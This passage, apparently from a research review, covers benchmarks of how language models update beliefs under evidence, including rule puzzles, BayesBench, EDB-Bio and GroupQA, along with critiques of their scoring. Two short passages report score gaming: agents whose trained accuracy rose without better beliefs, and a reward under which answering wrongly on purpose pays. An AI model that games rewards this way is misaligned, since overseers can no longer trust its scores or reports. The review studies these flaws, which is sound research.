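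In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success with instructions in a version of Wason's task where models choose which triples to test instead of receiving them from the host. Most models tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess, which rarely exposes a guess that is too narrow. For example, someone who suspects "even numbers in ascending order" and tests only such triples will never learn that the rule allows any ascending numbers. The researchers asked models to construct a triple opposite in some respect to the last one, or to look for a second rule covering everything that the hidden rule excludes. For the six models that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Perhaps instructions help more when they change which evidence a model looks for than when they ask it to keep better track of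 the evidence it has.

This version needs more elaborate grading because the models state their guesses in their own words. Jhaveri and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a guess matches the hidden rule. They also have a language model translate the guess into a small program, which is run to check whether a proposed triple fits the guess. BeliefTrack requires models to answer with rule names inside a fixed tag, and its program for reading the answers never failed to extract a list, though extraction would be harder with free-form answers.

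### Training on the checker's score

The checker can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Xu and colleagues had the model write several answers to the same puzzle and rewarded each one according to its overlap with the correct list:

reward = number of rules on both lists / number of rules on either list

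If the correct list is "ascend" and "divisible by 3", the overlap reward gives 2/3 to a model that names both and wrongly adds "greater than 10", and 1/2 to a model that names only "ascend". An exact-match reward would give both answers zero. With everything else held fixed, Qwen3.5-9B had an average failure rate of 18.1% across both puzzles after training on rule puzzles with the overlap reward, compared with 31.1% with the exact-match reward.

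The hidden rules and faults in the test never appeared in training, so the model had not memorised the solutions. Training on one puzzle also helped with the other. After training only on rules, the model's Failed Stay rate on circuits fell from 43.2% to 20.0%, and its Failed Update rate fell from 62.7% to 21.4%. However, both puzzles present evidence in a numbered sequence, mark corrections and ask for a list of candidates. The transfer shows that the model learned something more general than facts about number triples, but not that it would handle a retraction in a news article any better. Its scores on two standard tests, of school mathematics and general knowledge, barely changed.

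The choice of reward matters because a correct belief can differ from the truth. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for an object under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and found nothing, so the object is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Suppose it is under cup 4. A language model that is told this and grades the agent's belief by how much of it is true gives full marks to "cup 4" and half marks to "cup 2 or 4". It rewards a lucky guess over the belief that the evidence supports. A program that computes the posterior gives "cup 4" no advantage.

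Flight recommendations provide some evidence that this distinction affects what models learn. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, report that training on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner made a model's behaviour nearly Bayesian, whereas training on the true answers fell short. (Outside a puzzle there is usually no exact posterior to train on, though a scoring rule such as the Brier score can serve as the reward once the outcomes are known.)

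Such training can raise scores without improving beliefs. Sin and colleagues used the exact posterior to reward agents for continuing to look while several answers remained possible and for answering once only one did. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including benchmarks the agents had not trained on. But the lists of possible answers that the agents wrote down did not consistently become more accurate. The agents had mainly stopped giving a final answer while their own lists still named several possibilities. Xu and colleagues rewarded the list itself, so their lower failure rates do reflect better lists.

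### Probabilities instead of lists

*BayesBench* (2026) measures probabilities, whereas a BeliefTrack list cannot show that a model considers one surviving rule more likely than another. The four BayesBench tasks reveal evidence over a conversation. A formula gives the correct posterior in two of them, where the model predicts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias or a new user's rating of a film.

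The film task divides the users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, into four types with different tastes, which make up 12%, 18%, 28% and 42% of users. The prompt gives these shares and each type's average rating for 50 films, and replaces titles and genres with neutral labels so that the model can't rely on knowledge of films. The model then sees one user's ratings one at a time and states which type the user belongs to. The reference posterior weights each type's share by the probability that a user of that type would give the observed ratings. For example, the odds of the 12% type against the 42% type start at about 0.29. A rating that is four times as likely from the 12% type raises them to 1.14, making that type slightly more likely than the other.

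The models answer with a letter, and the researchers read the token probability of each permitted letter. Models sometimes give one letter a higher probability regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers repeat the question with the letters reassigned and average the results. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 when A stands for heads and 0.5 when B does, its stated belief is 0.6.

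To score a belief about the user's type, *BayesBench* adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the reference and halves the total. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 is an exact match and 100 means the model and the reference put all their probability on different types. For coin tosses, it uses the average absolute difference between the model's estimate and the reference. Repeating the comparison as evidence arrives gives a belief trajectory, which can show whether a model moved too far or too little. The table gives the average distances for the film task, where lower is better.

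| Model | Distance, type of user | Distance, rating of a new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type of user, but their predictions of the next rating were further from the reference. *BayesBench* interprets this as a gap between inferring something about a user and using it. Two features of the test may contribute. The prompt leaves the new film out of each type's list of ratings, so a model has to estimate how each type would rate it, while the reference presumably uses the fitted ratings. The distance also penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. An answer of 20% for each, which uses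 no information about the user, is 20 points away, but an answer that gives 100% to three stars, the most likely rating, is 60 points away. Llama 3B may therefore have come closest partly because it spread its probabilities more evenly.

The larger models were overconfident in the coin task too, giving more extreme probabilities than the tosses justified. Smaller models were more sensitive to how the tosses were divided among messages, which does not affect the correct posterior. Qwen 3B's average error was 26.4 percentage points when each toss came in its own message, 15.3 when they came in tens, and 18.2 when all 100 came at once.

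### The same answer with different weight behind it

A model whose stated probability exactly matches the posterior may still respond incorrectly to the next piece of evidence. As in the earlier coin example, two observers can give the same probability but revise it by different amounts because one has seen many more tosses.

Li and colleagues tested whether language models keep track of this difference. They gave models 64 tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary that stated only the two totals. An ideal observer learns the same thing from both. They selected records and summaries that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen new tosses to each. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after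 a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far after both.

They also expressed the firmness of a belief as a number of tosses. Across many starting rates, they measured how strongly the final estimate depended on the old tosses and how strongly on the sixteen new ones:

weight of the old belief = 16 × (dependence on the old tosses / dependence on the new tosses)

The table shows the weights for four of the nine open models in the study. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, the old tosses count four times as much as the new ones, so every weight in the table should be 64.

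| Model | Next 100 tosses, record | Next 100 tosses, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depended on both the form of the evidence and the wording of the question, and larger models were no closer to 64. Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence afresh from the text each time, rather than storing it with their answer. The behavior of three of the models when they reasoned before answering supports this. They wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and calculated from the sum, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 for both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave a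 summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

Puzzles make these differences cheap to detect, because the author can generate more evidence and compute the next correct answer as well.

### From puzzles to real questions

These tests are attractive mainly because they are cheap and exact. Xu and colleagues generated more than 3,000 conversations for Qwen3.5-9B without paying anyone to label them, and anyone with the same rules will compute the same answer key. If a model memorises the test, researchers can generate another. When a model answers wrongly, they also know which piece of evidence it mishandled, which is rarely the case with real questions.

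However, a puzzle supplies much of what a reader of real evidence has to work out. BeliefTrack states what every hypothesis predicts and marks every correction. Someone reading two conflicting drug trials has to judge how strongly each result bears on the claim, and may have to discover that one of the trials is unsound. Under the puzzle's rules, the host's "I am certain" is not evidence, although the same words from a doctor who has examined the patient would be. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much of this context may become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

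Sensitivity to layout is another reason to doubt that these scores generalize. If a model updates differently when tosses are split into separate messages or replaced with totals, its score on one version of a coin puzzle may not predict its score on another, let alone how it responds to a medical paper.

Other results suggest that some habits carry over. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to look for counterexamples in number puzzles and found that the models also became better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* uses poker, where the hidden cards and the opponent's bets make the problem less artificial. Llama-3.1-70B's updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). Computing the reference posterior required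 a model of how the opponent plays.

*BayesBench* offers the closest comparison, because it tests the same seven models on puzzles and on real-life cases. In its other two tasks, models judge who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit and how urgently patients need care. No formula gives the posterior for these, so the answer keys are the readers' top-voted verdict and the urgency label in a medical dataset. The larger models, which had been too extreme about coins, also pushed intermediate medical cases towards the ends of the scale. Depending on the model, 54% to 95% of cases labelled "urgent" received the wrong label, often "emergency". The two patterns may have a common cause, but a model could exaggerate medical urgency out of caution and exaggerate coin biases for a different reason.

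## Mixed scientific evidence with known outcomes: EDB-Bio

Researchers can test belief revision on real evidence and still know the outcome by hiding the result of a completed experiment. Igoe and colleagues did this with EDB-Bio, released in October 2026. It contains 96,000 hypotheses from published biology for training models and another 6,000 for testing them. A model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

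### The hypotheses and the evidence

The hypotheses come from three public collections. Tahoe-100M records how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells. DepMap records which genes cancer cells need in order to grow. Researchers identify these by disabling genes with the editing tool CRISPR. The GWAS Catalog lists published associations between genetic variants and human traits, such as type 2 diabetes.

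One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib makes the gene LINC00342 more active in SNU-1, a laboratory line of cancer cells. The model is given six results. Encorafenib lowered the gene's activity by 28% in a line of lung cells and raised it by 45% in a line of skin cells. A different drug had no clear effect on the gene in SNU-1. The other three results concern unrelated drugs and cells. The hidden experiment tested encorafenib on SNU-1. Its result counts as support for the hypothesis if the gene's activity rose by more than 41% and the rise was statistically significant, and it met both conditions.

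In the drug data, 88% of the evidence consists of inconclusive results, and more than a third of the items are unrelated controls that a model should ignore. Each item is labeled with its type of evidence, such as "same drug as target, different cell line", and biologists ranked these types by relevance.

The answer key records whether the hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, not what probability a perfect reader would give after seeing six results, so Igoe and colleagues score each model over thousands of hypotheses.

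### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

Suppose a model thinks that a hypothesis has a 0.7 chance of being supported. If it states 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and states 1, the expected score is 0.30. If it hedges and states 0.5, the expected score is 0.25. Lower is better, so the model does best by stating what it thinks. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the general identity, which for a stated probability r and an actual probability p amounts to

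expected Brier score = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when r equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so it should exaggerate. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same defect. As *SanSi* (2026) points out, the expected reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on one option, so the reward trains the model to choose the right answer but not to state accurate probabilities.

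A strictly proper scoring rule needs only the stated probability and the outcome, so nobody has to judge whether the model's reasoning was sensible. In EDB-Bio, models write the probability inside a fixed tag and a program reads it, which worked for every completed answer.

### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues at the company Edison Scientific tested two leading commercial models and the open model Qwen3-30B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3-30B, called Ibis0, on EDB-Bio. The "direct" version states a probability immediately, and the "reasoning" version writes out its reasoning first. The team trained both with reinforcement learning, using 1 minus the Brier score as the reward. The "classifier" version outputs a number instead of text, and the team trained it with the logarithmic score, which is also a strictly proper scoring rule.

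AUROC in the table is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
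| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | not applicable |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses well above chance, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. Both models stated probabilities that were too low for how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported.

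The design of the benchmark probably explains some of this. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data are significant, and cells depend on the gene in 9.7% of the valid pairs of gene and cell line in DepMap. Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be supported, but they do not state this in the prompts they print. A model that starts with a probability near 0.1 because most drugs do not affect most genes has a realistic estimate for the biology, but one that is too low for the benchmark. Claude Opus 5's scores fit this explanation. It scored 0.338 on the drug data and 0.292 on DepMap, but 0.202 on the GWAS Catalog, which consists mostly of positive findings.

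However, telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse. A mistaken starting point may not be the whole problem, or the models may have applied the instruction badly.

The last column shows the results after a two-constant formula rescales each model's probabilities in each collection. This barely affects the ranking, but it brings GPT-5.6 Sol level with the reasoning version of Ibis0. Most of the commercial models' deficit therefore came from how they expressed probabilities rather than from how well they told good hypotheses from bad ones. But fitting the constants requires similar hypotheses with known outcomes, which a scientist working on a new question may not have.

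### Measuring an update in decibans

A Brier score grades only the stated belief. To measure the change that led to it, Igoe and colleagues use decibans (dB), a logarithmic unit from wartime codebreaking. A gain of 10 dB multiplies the odds by ten, and a gain of 3 dB roughly doubles them. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that long remained secret, illustrates the arithmetic with invented statistics about a man who has died. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1/4, or −6 dB. The odds rise because the man died in bed (+4.3 dB), his father died of heart failure (+3.8 dB), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (+10 dB). The total is about 12 dB, or 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

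Igoe and colleagues measure the weight a model gives each result by presenting the same hypothesis 17 times, with 0 to 16 results. Each prompt contains one more result than the last and is sent separately, so the model never sees its earlier answers. The weight of the newest result is the change in odds between consecutive answers, in decibans.

No formula gives the correct weight of a result from a lung cell for a hypothesis about a stomach cell. Igoe and colleagues instead check whether updates are the right size on average. They group updates that began from similar probabilities, then compare how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported after large updates and after updates close to zero. If a model raises its odds tenfold, the hypothesis should have ten times the odds of being supported. The slope β summarises this comparison:

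β = change in the actual log-odds of support / change in the model's log-odds

A β of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. A value below 1 means the model overreacts, and a value above 1 means it underreacts.

The direct version of Qwen3-30B had a β of 0.13 before training. If it raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.91, its odds rise from 1 to about 10, or by 10 dB. The outcomes justify only 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 dB, which raises the odds to 1.35 and the probability to about 0.57. Over sixteen results, this model moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.4 dB on average, but had the worst Brier score. It responded much too strongly to evidence, including evidence that pointed the wrong way.

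Every model overreacted by this measure. The direct version of Ibis0 had the β closest to 1, at 0.89, and was the only one whose 95% confidence interval included 1. The commercial models had β values between 0.13 and 0.89.

Two features of the calculation affect the comparison. Models that write their answers vary from one run to the next, and Igoe and colleagues took one answer at each step. This random variation looks like updating but is unrelated to the outcome, so it pushes β towards zero and exaggerates the overreaction. The calculation also leaves out steps where the stated probability did not change, which were 68% of steps for the direct version of Ibis0 and 1% for the classifier. The direct version's β of 0.89 therefore describes less than a third of its steps, and would not show whether the model had ignored evidence that should have changed its estimate slightly.

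*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, with every model updating too little. Its slope divides observed updates by expected ones, so a value below 1 means underreaction. The findings are compatible because that study compares updates with the predictions of Bayes' theorem, whereas β compares them with actual outcomes.

### The best forecaster with updates of the wrong size

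The Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score but a β of only 0.41. When it moved from 0.50 to 0.91, the outcomes justified a move to only about 0.72. Random variation cannot explain the excess, because the classifier gives the same answers on every run.

A model can get a good Brier score without interpreting the evidence well, because the score also reflects what the model knew beforehand. On the GWAS Catalog, the classifier gave the correct outcome an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any results, and seeing all sixteen raised that average by only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute this initial accuracy to variants that people tend to inherit together, since a model that has learned about one can predict another. β compares updates that start from similar beliefs, so initial accuracy does not raise it.

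Igoe and colleagues also split the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration and a credit for separating supported from unsupported hypotheses. The classifier had a larger penalty than the direct version of Ibis0 (0.0075 against 0.0020), but its larger credit (0.079 against 0.058) outweighed this. The classifier is the better choice for forecasting from a fixed set of evidence, but not for judging how much the latest experiment should change one's mind.

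### Supporting, refuting and inconclusive results

On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting ones and moved it little after inconclusive ones. These averages cover only the drug data and DepMap, because the GWAS Catalog contains no refuting results. They show that the models could tell the three types apart, but a small average change can hide large changes in both directions.

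A model may also be right to slightly lower the probability it assigns to a hypothesis after an inconclusive result. If encorafenib has no clear effect on a gene in one cell line, it is somewhat more likely to have no clear effect in another. The hypothesis fails if the hidden experiment shows no clear effect, as happened with about two thirds of the unsupported hypotheses in the drug data.

Among the trained models, the direct version of Ibis0 made updates whose sizes best matched the biologists' ranking of relevance, but the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.37 depending on the collection, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for the classifier. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually high weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects, which the biologists had ranked below measurements of the gene itself. All the models disagreed with the biologists about some genetic evidence, and Igoe and colleagues accept that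 the ranking may be wrong.

### The order of the evidence

If a model's stated probabilities reflect its beliefs, reordering the evidence should not change them. Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or last among nine neutral ones. The table gives the difference between the stated belief when the strong result came first and the average stated belief when it came later. The last column comes from a separate test in which models saw a supporting and a refuting result together.

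| Model | Effect of coming first (dB) | Residual for an opposing pair (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, direct | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

Even the classifier's order effect is small, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.56. Reasoning before answering lowered the order effect by about half a deciban in both Qwen3-30B and Ibis0.

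Other studies have found much larger effects. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), the order of the text shifted the decisions of two 27-billion-parameter models by 42 and 27 percentage points. A sham intervention alone cut these effects to 16 and 12 points, so sensitivity to order depends on more than how clearly a prompt organises the evidence. The direction of the effect also varies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model gave more weight to later messages on an arithmetic test, while *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found an advantage for web documents that came first. The effects in EDB-Bio may be small because the other nine results were neutral and so did not conflict with the strong one.

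### Adding up an opposing pair

The test closest to the two-study example at the start of this report uses a matched pair. Igoe and colleagues copied a clear supporting result and reversed the effect in the copy. They showed a model the original alone, the copy alone, and then both together. If the original adds 6 dB and the copy subtracts 4 dB, the pair should add 2 dB. The residual is the gap between the model's response to the pair and the sum of its two separate responses.

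Before training, the direct version of Qwen3-30B had a residual of 7.54 dB. An error of that size would move a model that should have stayed at 0.50 to 0.85 or 0.15. Training reduced the residual to 0.94 dB in the direct version of Ibis0, about five percentage points from 0.50, and to 0.98 dB in the reasoning version, but the classifier still had a residual of 4.16 dB. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest residual, 0.26 dB, without any training on EDB-Bio.

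The residual measures only whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model can have a low residual without weighing the evidence correctly. A program that never changed its answer would score zero. The direct version of Ibis0 often left its answer unchanged in the main test, so some of its improvement may come from making smaller updates. Igoe and colleagues also averaged over the two possible orders of each pair, so the residual does not show whether models favoured the result they read last.

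Zero is also not exactly the right target, because a hypothesis can fail through either no effect or the opposite effect. Suppose the hidden experiment has a 1/2 chance of finding a rise, a 1/3 chance of finding nothing and a 1/6 chance of finding a fall, roughly the proportions in the drug data. Suppose also that an experiment on other cells shows a rise with probability 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05 in these three cases, and a fall with probability 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. Bayes' theorem then gives a weight of +7.8 dB to a rise alone, −6.7 dB to a fall alone and +2.2 dB to both together, but the separate weights add up to only +1.1 dB. Seeing both results makes it less likely that the drug does nothing, which neither weight captures alone. A perfect reasoner would therefore have a residual of about 1 dB here. The differences among the lowest scores may mean little, but a residual of 7.54 dB is hard to explain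 this way.

### What the training taught

Training on strictly proper rules improved Qwen3-30B's Brier score in all three versions and raised β from 0.13 to 0.89 in the direct version. But the classifier version shows that such training does not guarantee that updates will be consistent or the right size. The classifier differed from the other two versions in both its scoring rule and its form of output, so it is unclear from the study which difference was responsible.

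The choice of rule can matter even though all strictly proper rules reward the same honest answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of one open model on news questions, using a different strictly proper rule for each of the five copies. All five improved on the original model's Brier score of 0.186, scoring between 0.165 and 0.173. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 0.5. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences.

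The choice of scoring rule also matters when a model picks the answer it rates. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for correct answers to the reward for honest confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns one point. With the logarithmic score, a model that knowingly gives a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, scores about −0.30 on average, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier score, the expected reward for honest confidence always rises with the chance of being right. EDB-Bio avoids the problem because the hypothesis is fixed.

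To see what the classifier had learned, Igoe and colleagues trained it on two collections and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating supported from unsupported hypotheses. On the GWAS Catalog and the drug data, it scored worse than always answering 0.5. Half of the hypotheses in every collection are supported, so a model can improve its calibration on an unfamiliar collection just by learning to expect that half are supported. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed balance may explain why the calibration improvement carried over.

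A much simpler program also did well on the drug data, though it saw only the numbers in the results and no names of drugs, genes or cells. It scored 0.221, close to the classifier's 0.206 and better than the two commercial models, which scored about 0.34. A good part of the advantage from training may therefore come from learning how such numbers relate to outcomes in this benchmark, rather than from learning biology.

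The team that built the test also trained the model that scored best on it, so outside replication would be valuable. They have released the data, the models and the training logs. They report that 53% of the hidden results in the GWAS test set appeared as evidence during training, but that removing every such overlap changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by no more than 0.005.

Every hypothesis in EDB-Bio is either supported or not, and every result is a short structured summary with a label for its relevance. Scientists reading a paper have to work out the relevance themselves. The labels can also be misleading. In one example from Igoe and colleagues, a label gives the malaria drug artesunate the same mechanism as belumosudil, although the two share only the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist". Ibis0's written reasoning included doubt that the mechanisms were the same,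 and then set the result aside because it was inconclusive anyway.

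## Contested questions with documents on both sides: GroupQA

Every hypothesis in EDB-Bio came with a hidden result to check against, but many questions that people ask a chatbot with web access don't. A search for whether caffeine improves long-term memory finds pages that say it does and pages that say it doesn't. In January 2026, Atharv Naphade introduced GroupQA in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* to study what models do with conflicting pages. GroupQA contains 1,635 yes/no questions and 15,058 web documents that take one side or the other.

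### Labelling the documents

Naphade had GPT-4o write questions on 95 topics, turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, and searched Google for both. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each document as affirmative, negative or neutral, though the paper's appendix mentions only GPT-4o-mini as a labeller. Naphade dropped a question if the two models disagreed or if the search did not find at least one document on each side. The average question has 4.5 documents for "yes" and 4.7 for "no". Naphade left out neutral documents, so GroupQA has plenty of mixed evidence but no deliberately ambivalent evidence.

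Labelling a document's stance is the easier of a grader's two jobs because it doesn't require deciding who is right. Naphade checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 99. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%, which would be tolerable for averages over thousands of documents.

A bigger problem arises after the labelling, because the models under test see only one paragraph from each document, which a small program picks for its similarity to the question. One item labelled "no" on whether the diamond industry helps the economies of mining regions is a bibliography entry for an article about rice farming and small-scale mining in Liberia. The full document may well oppose the claim, but this paragraph contains no argument against it. When Naphade asked the tested models which side each document supported, they gave the labelled stance in about 76% of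 cases. Some of the mismatches may be the models' fault, and some may come from paragraphs that take no stance.

The labels also don't show how strong a document is. A separate strength rating, made during labelling, classed 38% of the "yes" documents as strong or medium but only 12% of the "no" documents. Naphade considered these ratings too subjective to use in the experiments. But if they are even roughly right, a set with equal numbers of documents on each side will often favour "yes", and a reader's belief should shift towards "yes".

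### Plasticity and a figure that does not fit

According to the main text, the models' stated beliefs are token probabilities. The probability of "yes" is divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", once without documents and once with them. Plasticity is the average size of the update, ignoring its direction:

plasticity = average of |posterior − prior| over all questions

The paper reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B, and concludes that larger models are more rigid. But these figures seem to be the change in each model's average probability of "yes" rather than its plasticity. Llama's average rose by 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688, and DeepSeek's by 0.078, from 0.551 to 0.629. Rises and falls cancel out in an average, so if a model's probability rose by 0.3 on half the questions and fell by 0.3 on the rest, the average would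 not change, but the plasticity would be 0.3.

The change in the average can be misleading. Gemini-2.5-FL's average moved only from 0.640 to 0.641, but it reversed its answer on 21.5% of questions, the highest share of any model.

Naphade also fitted a curve to ten models from the Llama and Qwen families, using 100 questions:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

The curve gives about 0.147 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.119 for one with 70 billion, a drop of about a fifth rather than a factor of ten. The 70-billion figure is sixteen times the one reported for Llama-3.1-70B. The curve explains less than half of the variation among the ten models. Larger models may be somewhat less responsive to documents, but GroupQA is weak evidence for this.

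### Paraphrases against distinct documents

The other two measures concern the final yes/no answer. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer reverses. The flip threshold is the average number of documents needed to reverse the answer, counting only the questions on which it reversed.

For 200 questions, Naphade gave models only documents that opposed their initial answer, adding them one at a time, up to ten. The documents were distinct in one condition and a language model's paraphrases of a single document in the other. The first column of results below is for the complete sets, which have documents on both sides.

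| Model | Flip rate, complete set | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrases | Threshold, distinct | Threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in every model, but required more documents on average. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly.

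The two averages cover different sets of questions, so the higher thresholds don't necessarily mean that each paraphrase was less persuasive. If every answer that flipped with distinct documents had flipped just as early with paraphrases, the whole difference in thresholds would come from the additional flips, which would have needed an average of five to eight paraphrases, depending on the model. Llama's results suggest that this explains only part of the difference, since one or two distinct documents were more effective than one or two paraphrases for that model.

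Late flips may also make the comparison between paraphrases and distinct documents unfair. The average question has fewer than five distinct documents on each side, whereas a language model can write any number of paraphrases. If the paraphrase runs were longer, they gave the models more chances to change their answers. The paper does not report whether the two conditions were matched for length, so some of the advantage of repetition may be due to longer runs.

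Repetition still seems to have had some effect. A paraphrase of a document that the model has already read should add nothing, whatever the truth about caffeine, so a flip after the first paraphrase looks like an error even without an answer key. With a limit of ten documents, the average thresholds of 1.67 to 2.24 are possible only if at least 7% to 14% of the flips came after the first paraphrase. The paraphrases may not have been equivalent, however, since a second wording might make an argument clearer or restore a detail that the first had lost.

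Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, give a reason to take that doubt seriously. They asked questions about invented events, so models had to get the answers from the documents, and every document had passed a check that it contained enough information to answer the question. Replacing one document with a paraphrase lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points. Extra copies or paraphrases did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 72.6% of questions correctly with a single document, 72.1% with five copies and 71.6% with five paraphrases. Five documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, raised its accuracy to 87.8%.

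Ross and colleagues describe their result as somewhat contrary to earlier findings on paraphrases, and point out that GroupQA has no ground truth and does not isolate the model's prior. But the two experiments measure different things. The earlier one measured accuracy, which would improve if the model got a missing fact, and repeating a document can't supply one. In GroupQA, where documents support both sides, repetition can still change which side the model favors.

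(The choice of grader mattered here too. Ross and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the reference answers, and it accepted 32.0% of all answers without an exact match. Exact-match scores fell as documents were added, because the answers got longer, so that rule would have hidden the benefit of varied documents.)

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition sways models that have no prior belief about the answer. They gave 13 open models two contradictory tables about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to a made-up source. Models generally preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original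 preferences. This is better evidence than GroupQA that models treat repetition as support for a claim, because neither a remembered fact nor a difference in argument quality can explain the reversal.

### Balanced documents, order and self-reports

In another GroupQA experiment, models started with one document on each side before receiving further documents against their initial answer. They flipped less often and needed more documents to do so. Repetition also became less effective, though only Llama was consistently influenced more by distinct documents than by paraphrases.

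Under the simplest Bayesian calculation, two equally strong documents on opposite sides leave the odds unchanged, so each new document should have the same weight as before. The model should become harder to sway only if it learned something from the conflict, such as that web documents on this question are unreliable. GroupQA cannot distinguish that inference from a general tendency to keep the same answer.

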